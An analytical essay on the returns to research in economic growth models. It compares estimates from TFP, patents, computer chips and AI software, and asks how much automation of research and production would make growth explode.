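### New kinds of technology

Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel object that studying individual technologies misses the main way technology advances. According to Clancy's summary of their 2021 essay in a review for the OECD, they argue that most progress comes from entirely new kinds of technology, as when people invented cars instead of breeding faster horses. Each technology could then run into diminishing returns without research as a whole becoming less productive.

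Guzey and Rischel also reject TFP as a measure of innovation. American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, even though chips and crop yields kept improving, and they consider it absurd to conclude that technology went backwards. Measuring chips directly avoids this problem. Their argument about new technologies applies to chips, but it suggests that φ is higher for computing as a whole than for density, which leaves out gains from new kinds of processor. The argument is therefore a stronger challenge to the general claim that ideas are getting harder to find than to the high value of r for hardware.

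Clancy replies with evidence from Bloom and colleagues that covers a succession of technologies. Doctors have moved from one type of cancer treatment to another, but the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006. Companies can also move into new technologies when the old ones are no longer profitable. Bloom and colleagues followed 469 American companies over three decades and found that research productivity, measured by sales growth per unit of research effort, fell 9-fold on average. This decline implies a φ of about -0.1.

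Both replies have weaknesses. Cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, and measured by all publications instead of clinical trials, its productivity fell by only about a sixth between 1975 and 2006. The company data include only firms with at least two consecutive decades of records, so they leave out many start-ups, which are often the firms that introduce new technologies. Clancy also notes that profits can rise simply because a firm enters a larger market. The evidence makes it unlikely that new technologies fully offset diminishing returns, but it does not show how large the offset is.

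### Density, cost and performance

Density is only one way to measure a chip. Kressel, another contributor to the OECD volume, accepts that doubling the number of transistors has become harder but points out that much research now aims at other goals, such as energy efficiency. The research series includes this effort, but density does not capture its results. If half the effort in 2014 went to such goals and none did in 1971, r for density rises to almost 7. The blog Nintil calls transistor count the most optimistic version of Moore's law, because other measures of chips are improving more slowly than before.

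The table applies the change-of-units rule to two alternatives to density, with effort growing by 6.8% a year and λ = 1. For each measure, k is its growth rate divided by that of density.

| Measure of knowledge | Growth per year | k | β | φ | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | 35% | 1 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 5.1 |
| Computation per dollar | 27.5% | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 4.0 |
| AI performance from smaller transistors alone | 18% | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 2.6 |

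The growth rate for computation per dollar comes from *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy. *GATE* takes its value for r from a 2023 estimate by Tom Davidson rather than from Bloom and colleagues. Davidson used data from 2006 to 2022 on graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs. His central estimate of r is 5.2, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1. The central estimate is close to the 5.1 for density, although the output measure, the period and the type of chip all differ.

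*GATE* combines this r with a λ of 0.4, which gives a β of 0.077 (written φ_H in the model) and a φ of 0.92. That φ is higher than 0.8 only because of the stronger duplication. The model also allows β to be about ten times higher or lower. At the upper end, β is 0.77 and the same λ gives an r of only 0.5. Hardware research alone could then not sustain an explosion, even if machines did all of it. This range is much wider than the historical data suggest, but those data cannot rule out a change in how chips improve.

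Such a change seems to be under way. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) cites work by Davies and Sankaralingam on three generations of manufacturing technology, from 12 to 3 nanometres. Moore's law predicts an 8-fold improvement over three generations, but the smaller transistors delivered at most a 2.9-fold improvement for transformers, the type of neural network behind most current AI. If each generation took two years, performance from this source grew by 18% a year, as in the last row of the table.

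An r of 2.6 may still be too high for recent years. The conversion assumes that performance has always been the same power of density. If performance instead kept pace with density until recently and then fell behind, its growth slowed, which suggests that progress became harder. If performance growth fell from 35% to 18% a year within a decade while research effort kept rising by 6.8% a year, φ for that decade would be about 0.5 and r about 1.9. Faster growth in research effort would lower both.

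But engineers also improve chips by designing them better. According to the same paper, specialised designs made with the old 12-nanometre technology can run trained AI models 2.5 times as fast as general-purpose designs made at 7 nanometres, and train them 2.2 times as fast. If a design gain of 2.5 multiplied the 2.9 from smaller transistors, the total would be 7.3, close to the 8 that Moore's law predicts. However, chip makers can switch from general-purpose to specialised designs only once, so later gains would have to come from better specialised designs.

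A paper that proposes automating chip design concludes that research on chip architecture now yields more than shrinking transistors does. It reports that AI agents can turn a design idea into something testable in minutes instead of months. Automation could therefore raise research effort in design much sooner than in manufacturing, where engineers must build and run physical equipment. The r of 5 comes from decades in which transistors kept shrinking, so it may be a poor guide to what the additional design research would achieve.

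## Progress in AI software

A company must wait for factories to make better chips, but it can install a better algorithm on its existing chips within hours. An explosion driven by software could therefore start sooner than one driven by hardware, and it would not need a growing economy to fund it. According to Tadepalli, published central estimates of r, the returns to research, for software lie between 0.8 and 4. The threshold for an explosion with fixed hardware is 1.

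### Measuring software by the computation it saves

The usual measure of software, A, is the work it does per unit of computation. If a new chess program plays as well as the old one with half the computation, A has doubled. Chess players would use Elo ratings, which behave more like the logarithm of efficiency. Replacing A with its logarithm moves the boundary at φ = 1.

When AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, η is 1 in these units, because better software acts as more researchers. Growth then explodes if r is above 1. The r in this condition concerns the computation needed to run a model, but most estimates of r use the computation needed to train one. The two can diverge, because a company can train a smaller model for longer and then need less computation to run it. Tadepalli cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much computation in training cuts the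 computation needed to run a model roughly tenfold. A company with a fixed number of chips could not keep increasing training computation to get these savings.

### Chess, computer vision and language models

The progress of Stockfish, a free chess program, is unusually well documented. Erdil and colleagues measure how much less computation newer versions needed to play as well as older ones between 2013 and 2024. They estimate an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so doubling research effort yields slightly less than a doubling of efficiency. An r of 1 is only just over one standard error away.

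Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added neural networks. People outside chess did most of the research on neural networks, and Erdil and colleagues warn that such spillovers can distort estimates. If the measured effort leaves out this research, the estimate of 0.83 may be too high.

The standard test for computer vision is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimate that the computation needed for a given accuracy halves every nine months. Efficiency thus grows 2.5-fold a year, a continuously compounded rate of 92%. The 95% interval for the halving time is 4 to 25 months, so the rate could be anywhere from 33% to 208%.

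r cannot be calculated precisely from such data. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate it at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill report 1.26 for vision and 1.89 for language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

The table adds the φ that follows from each r, since φ = 1 - λ/r.

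| Software | Estimate by | r | Range | φ if λ = 1 | φ if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | -0.20 | 0.40 |
| Vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.47 | 0.74 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1, and it depends heavily on how fast research effort grew. One study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 found that the computation needed to train a model to a given performance halved every 8.4 months, which means efficiency grew 99% a year. An r of 1.89 then implies that research effort grew 52% a year. Tadepalli's figure for staff growth at leading AI laboratories is 86% a year, which would lower r to 1.15.

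These values of φ are far above the -2.1 for TFP, but the units are so different that the comparison isn't very informative. Software is easier to compare with chips, because the work an AI system does per dollar is computation per dollar times work per unit of computation. Doubling either factor doubles the number of artificial researchers a given budget can run. Computation per dollar had an r of about 4, so doubling it has historically required a much smaller increase in research effort than doubling work per unit of computation.

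### Separating efficiency from capability

Tadepalli objects that the usual models treat enough weak researchers as equal to one strong researcher. That would imply that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates efficiency from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, progress is eventually limited by how fast people do the remaining tasks, while improving only capability spreads the same computation over more tasks.

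Both have to improve fast enough relative to research effort. Tadepalli combines four estimates for efficiency. The table shows the r that each would give on its own if research effort grew 86% a year.

| What the estimate measures | Growth per year | Weight | r on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation to run open models at a fixed score on a science test | 117% | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Computation to train language models | 99% | 1/6 | 1.15 |
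| Computation to train vision models | 92% | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Gains in language models that do not depend on their size | 9% | 1/6 | 0.10 |
| Weighted average | 92% | | 1.07 |

The first estimate gets half the weight because it is the only one that measures the cost of running models instead of training them. It comes from the prices of a small set of models between April 2024 and November 2025, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The 86% figure for research effort is the average of two similar estimates of staff, one for OpenAI and one for AI laboratories generally.

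The estimated r is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. At that value, each doubling of research effort makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to sustain constant growth.

Even if the central estimate is right, an explosion could be far off. If AI can already do all the research, λ is 0.5 and efficiency is growing by 92% a year, the explosion would come after 33 years at r = 1.07 and in less than 5 years at r = 1.89.

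Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers capability from data by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it, then finds the length at which AI succeeds half the time. Since 2023 that length has doubled every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software and the rest to larger training runs. He also estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people.

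On these assumptions, capability returns are 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. But the estimate that each doubling automates 60% of the remaining work comes from just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. If Tadepalli had used all 27 tasks longer than an hour, that share would have been only 30%, and capability returns would have been about 1.4, which is only a little above the threshold of 1.

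### Why 49% is not a probability

To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values for the six quantities in the calculation:

- In 49% of the draws, both conditions held and the model exploded.
- In 37%, only capability improved fast enough.
- In 7%, only efficiency did.
- In the remaining 7%, neither did.

Tadepalli warns against reading the first figure as a 49% chance of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence and the data are too noisy and too old to support a precise probability. For example, he treats every value from 0 to 0.83 as equally likely for the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, because no direct estimate exists.

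The choice of weights also has a large effect. In Tadepalli's simulation, efficiency improved fast enough in 56% of the draws. That share would be about 76% with the same spread but a central growth rate of 117%, taken from the estimate that measures running costs. If research effort had grown by 115% a year instead, the upper end of his range, the share would be about 29%. The simulation also cannot account for errors in the model itself, which leaves out the computation researchers use for experiments.

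The simulation is more useful for showing which measurements matter. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the model explodes, while knowing all five other quantities together would remove 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress exploded, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

### Experiments need chips

AI researchers test ideas by training models, so they need computation as well as staff. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computation makes up about two thirds of research spending and that spending on it grew 3.7-fold a year, a continuous rate of 131%. Averaging this with staff growth of 85%, weighted by share of spending, gives growth in total research effort of 115% a year. Dividing Tadepalli's 92% by this figure lowers r from 1.07 to 0.80.

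Experiments also affect the threshold. With the same spending shares, doubling the number of researchers on a fixed number of chips raises research effort by only 26%. This makes η one third, so an explosion requires r above 3.

Better software can offset this if it also reduces the computation that experiments need. If researchers can learn as much from an experiment that takes half the computation, the same chips support twice as many experiments. η and the threshold then both return to 1. But researchers may have to test new ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips can run only a few such tests, however many artificial researchers it has.

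In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between research staff and computation, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If all research computation counts, the elasticity is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so additional researchers can make up for a shortage of chips quite well. If only experiments near the size of the leading models count, it is -0.10 (standard error 0.18), which is effectively zero and means that researchers cannot replace chips at all.

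The two results support opposite forecasts, and the choice between them depends on how large an experiment must be to be useful. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that additional AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of AI research without a shortage of computation holding it back. He thinks this rules out the strongest bottleneck theories but not a bottleneck that appears later. However, laboratories were still adding chips during this period, so the speedup does not show how research would progress with fixed hardware.

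### Head counts and short records

The number of employees is a rough measure of research effort, because a company's staff includes people who do no research and new researchers take time to become productive. As with chips, a narrow count can grow much faster than a broad one. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector grew by only about 23% a year. Using that figure would raise r above 4. Leading laboratories surely did more of the relevant research than the average AI company, but they also used ideas from other companies.

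The growth rates for efficiency and research effort also come from different periods. Staff numbers at leading laboratories rose rapidly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, while three of Tadepalli's four efficiency estimates cover roughly the decade before. Suppose the true r is 2 and research effort grew by 30% a year until 2022 and by 86% a year afterwards. Efficiency would have grown by about 60% a year in the earlier period. Dividing that 60% by the later 86% gives an r of 0.7, which would wrongly rule out an explosion.

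Matching the periods helps, because software adjusts to a change in research effort much faster than TFP does. At λ = 0.5 and efficiency growth of 92%, half the gap to the new long-run rate closes in about a year and a half. The estimate from running costs best matches the period of the staff data and gives an r of 1.36, but it covers only 20 months.

Research effort also includes work on data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models with every combination of yearly model designs and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. Better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better model designs 3.7-fold. Data work also takes money, and people outside the laboratories do some of the labour, so counting only laboratory employees may leave out much of the effort behind this progress.

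These models were far smaller than commercial ones, so the result may not hold for larger models. But it is consistent with Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which suggests that better data may account for most software progress. Epoch AI also warns that relaxing the statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten.

### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

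Some algorithms help large models much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which a new design saves 10% in a small training run but makes a large one four times as efficient. If a company discovers the design and then builds many more chips, the measured gain approaches fourfold. But part of that gain comes from the extra chips, which the company would not have in an explosion with fixed hardware.

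The fourth estimate in Tadepalli's average addresses this problem. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old language models with and without particular innovations and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700. The remaining factor of 2.6 is only 9% a year, which is why r is 0.10 in that row of the table.

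That figure is too pessimistic for today's laboratories, since they already have enough chips to benefit from many scale-dependent designs. The relevant measure is how much a new design would help on the hardware that exists when researchers discover it. Davidson thinks AI companies probably compare new algorithms with old ones every few months. Training runs grow little in that time, so he expects the bias to be small.

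His example shows how to remove it. Suppose a company uses three times as much computation for its 2026 model as for its 2025 model, and the old algorithms would have needed ten times the 2025 amount to reach the same performance. The measured gain is ten divided by three, or about 3.3-fold. The company should instead train a model with the new algorithms and the 2025 amount of computation, then estimate how much computation the old algorithms would need to match it. If they would need 2.5 times as much, the relevant gain is 2.5-fold.

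In this example, the correction lowers annual growth in efficiency, and therefore r, by about a quarter. An r of 1.89 would remain well above 1, but a decline of only 7% would bring Tadepalli's 1.07 below the threshold. But his average already includes a partial correction, because it gives the 9% estimate a weight of one sixth. Without that estimate, r would be 1.26.

### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

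New data from OpenAI suggest that progress accelerated in 2026. Language models first learn to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI has since reached losses below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

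In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to these data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Loss is not a measure of A, however. A common approximation is

L = L_min + c C^(-a)

where C is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software, c and a are constants, and L_min is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. If C grows at a constant rate, the loss falls more and more slowly. A faster fall therefore means that the growth of C itself has accelerated. The growth rate of C is

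annual fall in loss / [a (L - L_min)]

This result is very sensitive to L_min. With a loss of 0.8 and an a of 0.15, C has recently grown 8-fold a year if L_min is 0.3, but 32-fold if it is 0.5. If OpenAI's training runs grew 4.5-fold a year, the rate Tadepalli cites for leading models, software improved 1.8-fold a year in the first case and 7-fold in the second. With research effort growing by 86% a year, r is 0.7 in the first case and 2.3 in the second, so the same loss data are compatible with values of r both below and above 1.

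The acceleration may also be specific to pretraining at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from training after pretraining, which the loss does not measure. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

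Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indices show no break in trend like the one in the loss. METR hypothesizes that models may differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. Mowshowitz also mentions a change in how the models split text into tokens and the small amount of test data as possible sources of error, but he doubts that the acceleration is an artefact.

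### Weaker diminishing returns or more research effort

Even if software progress did accelerate suddenly, a constant φ cannot explain it, however high φ is. Knowledge accumulates gradually, so it changes the growth rate gradually. For growth to rise sevenfold within months, either research effort must have jumped or each unit of effort must have become more productive, which means a higher δ.

Growth in head counts alone cannot explain such a jump. Effort would have to rise sevenfold if λ = 1, which would take more than two years at 86% annual growth, and 49-fold if λ = 0.5.

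But head counts leave out work by AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counts the company's use of agents among its research inputs and compares it with the cost of human labour. This comparison does not show how much useful research the agents do. Davidson estimates that AI labour has doubled the speed of research, which would explain only part of a sevenfold acceleration.

The rest could be a temporary rise in δ. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem around March 2026, two years of delayed research and a large stock of unused computation took effect together. If so, the average over the whole period describes research better than either of METR's two straight lines. The lines imply an average fall of about 0.05 a year since GPT-3.5, twice the earlier rate but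 less than a third of the recent one.

Anthropic has also published its models' losses, which fall over time too. But Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that these losses leave out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's still-active comment thread, finds that on a broader capability index, OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled their rate of progress once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. If both accelerations came from adopting reinforcement learning for reasoning, they were separate one-time gains, not signs of continuing acceleration.

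Davidson, writing before OpenAI published its losses, draws a stronger conclusion from the general acceleration of AI progress. He argues that either AI has added more research labour than he expected, which implies a higher η, or a given amount of research has produced more progress, which implies a higher r. Growth explodes when rη is above 1, so he concludes that anyone who accepts that progress has accelerated must consider an explosion more likely.

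That inference holds only if the change lasts and does not come from more chips. A one-time rise in δ speeds up progress for a while but leaves r and η unchanged. Unmeasured research effort can also make r look too high. In the example with 7-fold software growth, r is 2.3 if effort grew by 86% a year, but it would be slightly below 1 if agents and experiments had raised that growth to 200%. To tell these cases apart, economists would need the amount of computation behind each model in OpenAI's data and a measure of research effort that includes agents and experiments.

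## How far the estimates differ by period, country and specification

Economists have estimated φ from national accounts, patents, crop yields, computer chips and chess programs, and each kind of data has its own measure of knowledge. The table lists the main estimates with values for both φ and λ. Only rows with the same entry under "Knowledge" share units, so φ and r can be compared directly only between those rows.

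| Study | Data | Knowledge (A) | Research effort | λ | φ | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | US, 1930s–2000s | TFP | Spending divided by wages | 1 (assumed) | -2.1 | 0.32 |
| Erdil and colleagues | US, 1948–2014 | TFP | Spending divided by wages | 1.33 (estimated) | -4.4 | 0.25 |
| Herzer | US, 1981–2014 | TFP | Researchers | 1 (assumed) | -1.7 | 0.37 |
| Herzer | 19 other OECD countries, 1981–2014 | TFP | Researchers | 1 (assumed) | -5.0 | 0.17 |
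| Kremer | World, Stone Age to 1990 | Technology inferred from population | Population | 1.2 (estimated) | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Roodman | World, 10,000 BC–2019 | Technology inferred from output | Population | 1 (assumed) | -0.35 or -3.5 | 0.74 or 0.22 |
| Abdih and Joutz | US, 1948–1997 | Patents | Scientists and engineers | 0.21 (estimated) | 1.44 | none |
| Porter and Stern | 17 rich countries, 1973–1993 | Patents | Scientists and engineers | 0.2–0.5 (estimated) | 0.84–1.19 | above 1 or none |
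| Bloom and colleagues | US corn, 1969–2009 | Yield | Two measures | 1 (assumed) | -6.2 or -3.5 | 0.14 or 0.22 |
| Bloom and colleagues | Chip makers, 1971–2014 | Transistor density | Spending divided by wages | 1 (assumed) | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Stockfish, 2013–2024 | Work per unit of computation | Work on the program | 1 (assumed) | -0.2 | 0.83 |
| Tadepalli | AI models, 2012–2025 | Work per unit of computation | Staff of AI laboratories | 1 (assumed) | 0.07 | 1.07 |

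(Roodman's two values assume that land received a third or a tenth of income. When φ is 1 or more, growth does not settle at a constant rate, so r has no value.)

The estimates vary mostly with how knowledge is measured. All four TFP estimates of φ are negative, with r between 0.17 and 0.37, while the patent estimates are close to 1 or above it. Kremer's and Roodman's figures are only roughly comparable with modern TFP estimates because they depend on a guess about land's share of income. Converting density into computation per dollar makes the chip and software rows comparable and lowers r for chips to about 4.

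### Averages across many studies

Neves and Sequeira (2018), in *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, used a meta-regression to relate earlier estimates of φ to features of the studies that produced them. The average estimate is a little below 1 and clearly above zero. In an earlier version, *The Production of Knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2017), the confidence interval for the average extends above 1, so fully endogenous growth remains possible.

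Across the two versions, φ tends to be higher when a study measures knowledge by patents, accounts for foreign inputs or controls for the passage of time. It tends to be lower in samples of only rich countries, in regional or industry data, and when economists use instrumental variables. Using instrumental variables keeps only the variation in knowledge that comes from some outside cause. This should lower the estimate if lasting advantages, such as good universities, raise both a country's stock of patents and its new patents.

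An average over studies with different units is hard to interpret. If the patent studies averaged 1 and the TFP studies -2.1, a combined average of 0.9 would mean the TFP studies had a weight of only 3%. An average close to 1 therefore mostly reflects the patent studies. Most of the TFP estimates in the table appeared after the meta-analysis.

Meta-analyses usually weight estimates by the inverse square of their standard errors, which also favours patent estimates. Abdih and Joutz's patent estimate of φ has a standard error of 0.06, compared with 2.51 for the TFP estimate by Erdil and colleagues, so it would count about 1,750 times as much. But a small standard error does not make a patent estimate accurate, because economists build the patent stock from the same series it is supposed to explain.

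Publication selection could also raise the average estimate. Suppose the true φ is 0.5, every study has a standard error of 0.3, and journals accept only estimates significantly above zero. The published estimates would then average 0.8. If the standard error were 0.06 instead, nearly every estimate would be published, and the average would stay at 0.5. Such selection therefore matters mainly for imprecise studies and cannot explain the high values in the most precise patent studies.

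Sequeira and Neves (2020) found an average λ of around 0.2 and some evidence of publication bias. Erdil and colleagues describe the result as fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs. If journals prefer studies in which research has a clear effect, the true average is lower. But errors in the data on research effort make the effect of research look weaker than it is.

The two averages do not yield a usable r, because "a little below 1" could mean a φ of 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95. With λ = 0.2, these values give an r of 1, 2 and 4. The averages also fit the American patent record poorly. With φ = 0.9 and λ = 0.2, patent applications should have grown by 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.2 × 4.3 = 2.6% a year between 1948 and 1997, but they grew by 1.7%.

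*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) is an example of what can go wrong when researchers move such values from one unit to another. The paper lists earlier estimates and uses φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.4 to illustrate how AI could affect American productivity growth. Most of the φ estimates on its list come from patents, but in its model A multiplies labour. In those units, American productivity data give a φ of about -0.2 if λ is 0.5.

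The choice greatly affects their argument that deep learning makes research depend more on capital and less on people. Capital grows with the economy, so better technology then provides more capital for research. Suppose the exponent on capital in the idea production function rises from 0.1 to 0.3 while the exponent on researchers falls from 0.4 to 0.2. In their model, long-run growth doubles if φ is 0.5 but rises by only 22% if φ is -0.2.

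Differences in units can also look like disagreements. Besiroglu and colleagues note that fully automated research would lead to unbounded growth if φ is above 0, whereas the threshold given earlier for the same case was -0.5. The two thresholds are equivalent, because the first refers to labour-augmenting technology and the second to TFP.

### Changing one thing at a time

Explaining why the estimates differ requires pairs of estimates that differ in a single respect. The last column of the table compares each pair by the ratio between the two values of β (which is 1 - φ), because this ratio is the same for every power of A. The gap between the two values of φ is a poor measure because it depends on the unit of knowledge. For example, a gap of 1 between two TFP estimates shrinks to 0.1 if knowledge is TFP to the power 10.

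| What changes | Data | φ | Larger β divided by smaller β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period: from 1930s–2000s to 1980s–2000s | US TFP, λ = 1 | -2.1 to -0.9 | 1.6 |
| Country: from the US to 19 others | Herzer's TFP data, λ = 1 | -1.7 to -5.0 | 2.2 |
| λ: from 1 to 0.2 | US TFP, 1930s–2000s | -2.1 to 0 | 3.1 |
| Research counted | US corn | -6.2 to -3.5 | 1.6 |
| Research counted: from broad to narrow | Chips, λ = 1 | 0.78 to 0.86 | 1.6 |
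| Research counted | US cotton | -1.5 to 1.9 | φ crosses 1 |
| Downward time trend removed | US patents, λ = 0.21 | 1.44 to 0.4 | φ crosses 1 |
| Constants for each year added | Patents in rich countries | 0.02 to 1.19 | φ crosses 1 |

Estimates of φ vary more with specification than with period or country. For American TFP, changing the assumed λ moves φ about twice as much as changing the decades studied. For patents, changing the treatment of time can move φ from one side of 1 to the other, which no change of units can do. Removing a trend lowers φ in the American data, but adding year fixed effects raises it in the cross-country comparison.

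The ranking is different for r. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.2 divides β by 3.1 but lowers r only from 0.32 to 0.20, while a different count of research effort changes r by the full ratio in the table. Estimates of whether growth could explode therefore depend more on which research economists count than on how much duplication among researchers they assume.

The comparison of periods is fairly clean for American TFP, but the later period contains only the recovery of the 1990s and its aftermath. In Porter and Stern's patent data, dropping the years before 1980 barely changes φ for a country's own stock, from 0.90 to 0.85. The sum of the effects of domestic and foreign knowledge, which matters for the rich countries as a group, rises from -0.11 to 1.21. Most of that increase comes from a coefficient that is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so it is better evidence of weak data than of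 a change around 1980.

The gap between Kremer's φ of 0.4 and Bloom and colleagues' -2.1 doesn't isolate the difference between ancient and modern growth, because the two estimates also differ in country, measure of technology, measure of effort and value of λ.

No clean comparison of countries exists. Herzer's two estimates measure partly different things, because he removed shared progress only from the sample of 19 countries. Luintel and Khan's differences between countries all come from a single coefficient. Besiroglu and colleagues list a study of the United States and Germany by Gong, Greiner and Semmler (2004), with φ between 0.1 and 0.83 and λ between 0.10 and 0.48. These ranges cover both countries and several specifications, so they do not isolate the effect of the country.

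The meta-regression cannot replace such pairs because it compares studies that differ in many ways at once. For example, countries with long patent records also tend to be rich and to have better data on research. In the meta-regression, φ is lower in rich countries, which is consistent with the very high estimates for emerging economies.

### Which estimates change the automation threshold

The condition for explosive growth in the model by Davidson and colleagues adds the automated share of production to the automated share of each kind of research, multiplied by its r. They use an r of 0.32 for general research, about 1 for software and 5 for hardware. If machines do the same share f of every activity, growth explodes when

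f × (1 + 0.32 + 1 + 5) > 1

which gives a threshold of just under 14%. Davidson and colleagues put it at 13%, a difference that rounding in the software value could explain. Automating only hardware research requires a share of 1/5, or 20%. Automating only software research requires about 100%, because its r is close to 1.

The next table repeats the calculation with other estimates. Each row changes only the value named in it, except the last, which combines low estimates for all three kinds of research.

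| Value of r | Every activity | Hardware research only | Software research only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original calibration | 14% | 20% | 100% |
| General research: 0.17 (Herzer's 19 countries) | 14% | 20% | 100% |
| Software: 0.83 (chess) | 14% | 20% | impossible |
| Software: 1.89 (language models) | 12% | 20% | 53% |
| Hardware: 2.6 (AI performance from smaller transistors) | 20% | 38% | 100% |
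| Hardware: 1.9 (possible value for a recent decade) | 24% | 53% | 100% |
| Hardware: 0.5 (upper end of *GATE*'s range for β) | 35% | impossible | 100% |
| 0.17, 0.83 and 0.5 together | 40% | impossible | impossible |

The φ for TFP, the subject of most of the dispute, hardly matters here. Even if general research had an r of zero, the threshold for automating every activity would rise only to 14.3%. The value for hardware matters most because it contributes 5 of the 7.32 in the original sum. It is also the value most sensitive to changes in technology, as the slower gains from shrinking transistors suggest.

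Whether software alone can drive an explosion depends on whether r is above 1. Some central estimates are above 1 and others are below it, and the intervals for chess and for Tadepalli's average include 1. If experiments need more chips than a laboratory has, even fully automating the researchers' work would not produce an explosion at any of the software values in the table.

The six-year scenario by Davidson and colleagues, with full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere, has more room for error. Its sum is 1 + 0.05 × 6.32 = 1.32, and replacing the software value with 0.83 still leaves 1.15. But two moderate changes, both within the range of current evidence, are enough to reverse the result. If r is 0.8 for software, which is Tadepalli's figure after counting the computation for experiments, and 2.6 for hardware, the sum is 0.996 and growth slowly fades.

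A laboratory where AI does 14% of the tasks is still below the threshold if people remain the bottleneck, so these percentages are not ordinary shares of tasks.

Patent estimates must be converted before they can be used in the condition, because doubling patents does not double anything in the model. If a 1% larger patent stock raises TFP by 0.1%, r for TFP is a tenth of r for patents. The meta-analytic averages, read as φ = 0.9 and λ = 0.2, then give an r for TFP of 0.2 for general research, close to the direct TFP estimates. The agreement is only rough, because φ could equally be read as 0.95, which would double the result, and the link between patents and TFP is uncertain.

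### When machines do nearly everything

The value for general research becomes important when no separate boom in chips or software contributes to growth. Suppose machines do all the work in production and general research, but a fixed factor such as land still receives 10% of income. Doubling the number of machines then raises output by slightly less than double, so the automated share of production in the formula is 0.9. Growth explodes if

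0.9 + r > 1

or r > 0.1. At λ = 1, this means β below 10 and φ above -9. The economy then works like the one in Kremer's model, with machines in place of people and the fixed factor in place of farmland.

Every r in the first table is above 0.1, including the 0.14 for corn. The estimate by Erdil and colleagues is still about 0.13 at two standard errors below its central value, provided that research effort has some effect on productivity. The conclusion is weaker when λ is less certain. At λ = 0.2, β has to be below 2 instead of 10. The American data meet this condition, with a β of about 1 at that λ. They fail only if λ is below about 0.07, in which case doubling the number of researchers would raise the flow of new knowledge by less than 5%.

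The share of the fixed factor matters more than the exact value of φ:

| Fixed factor's share of income | r must exceed | φ must exceed (λ = 1) | TFP estimates that meet the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | -9 | All four |
| 20% | 0.20 | -4 | The three American ones |
| 30% | 0.30 | -2.3 | Bloom and colleagues; Herzer for the US |
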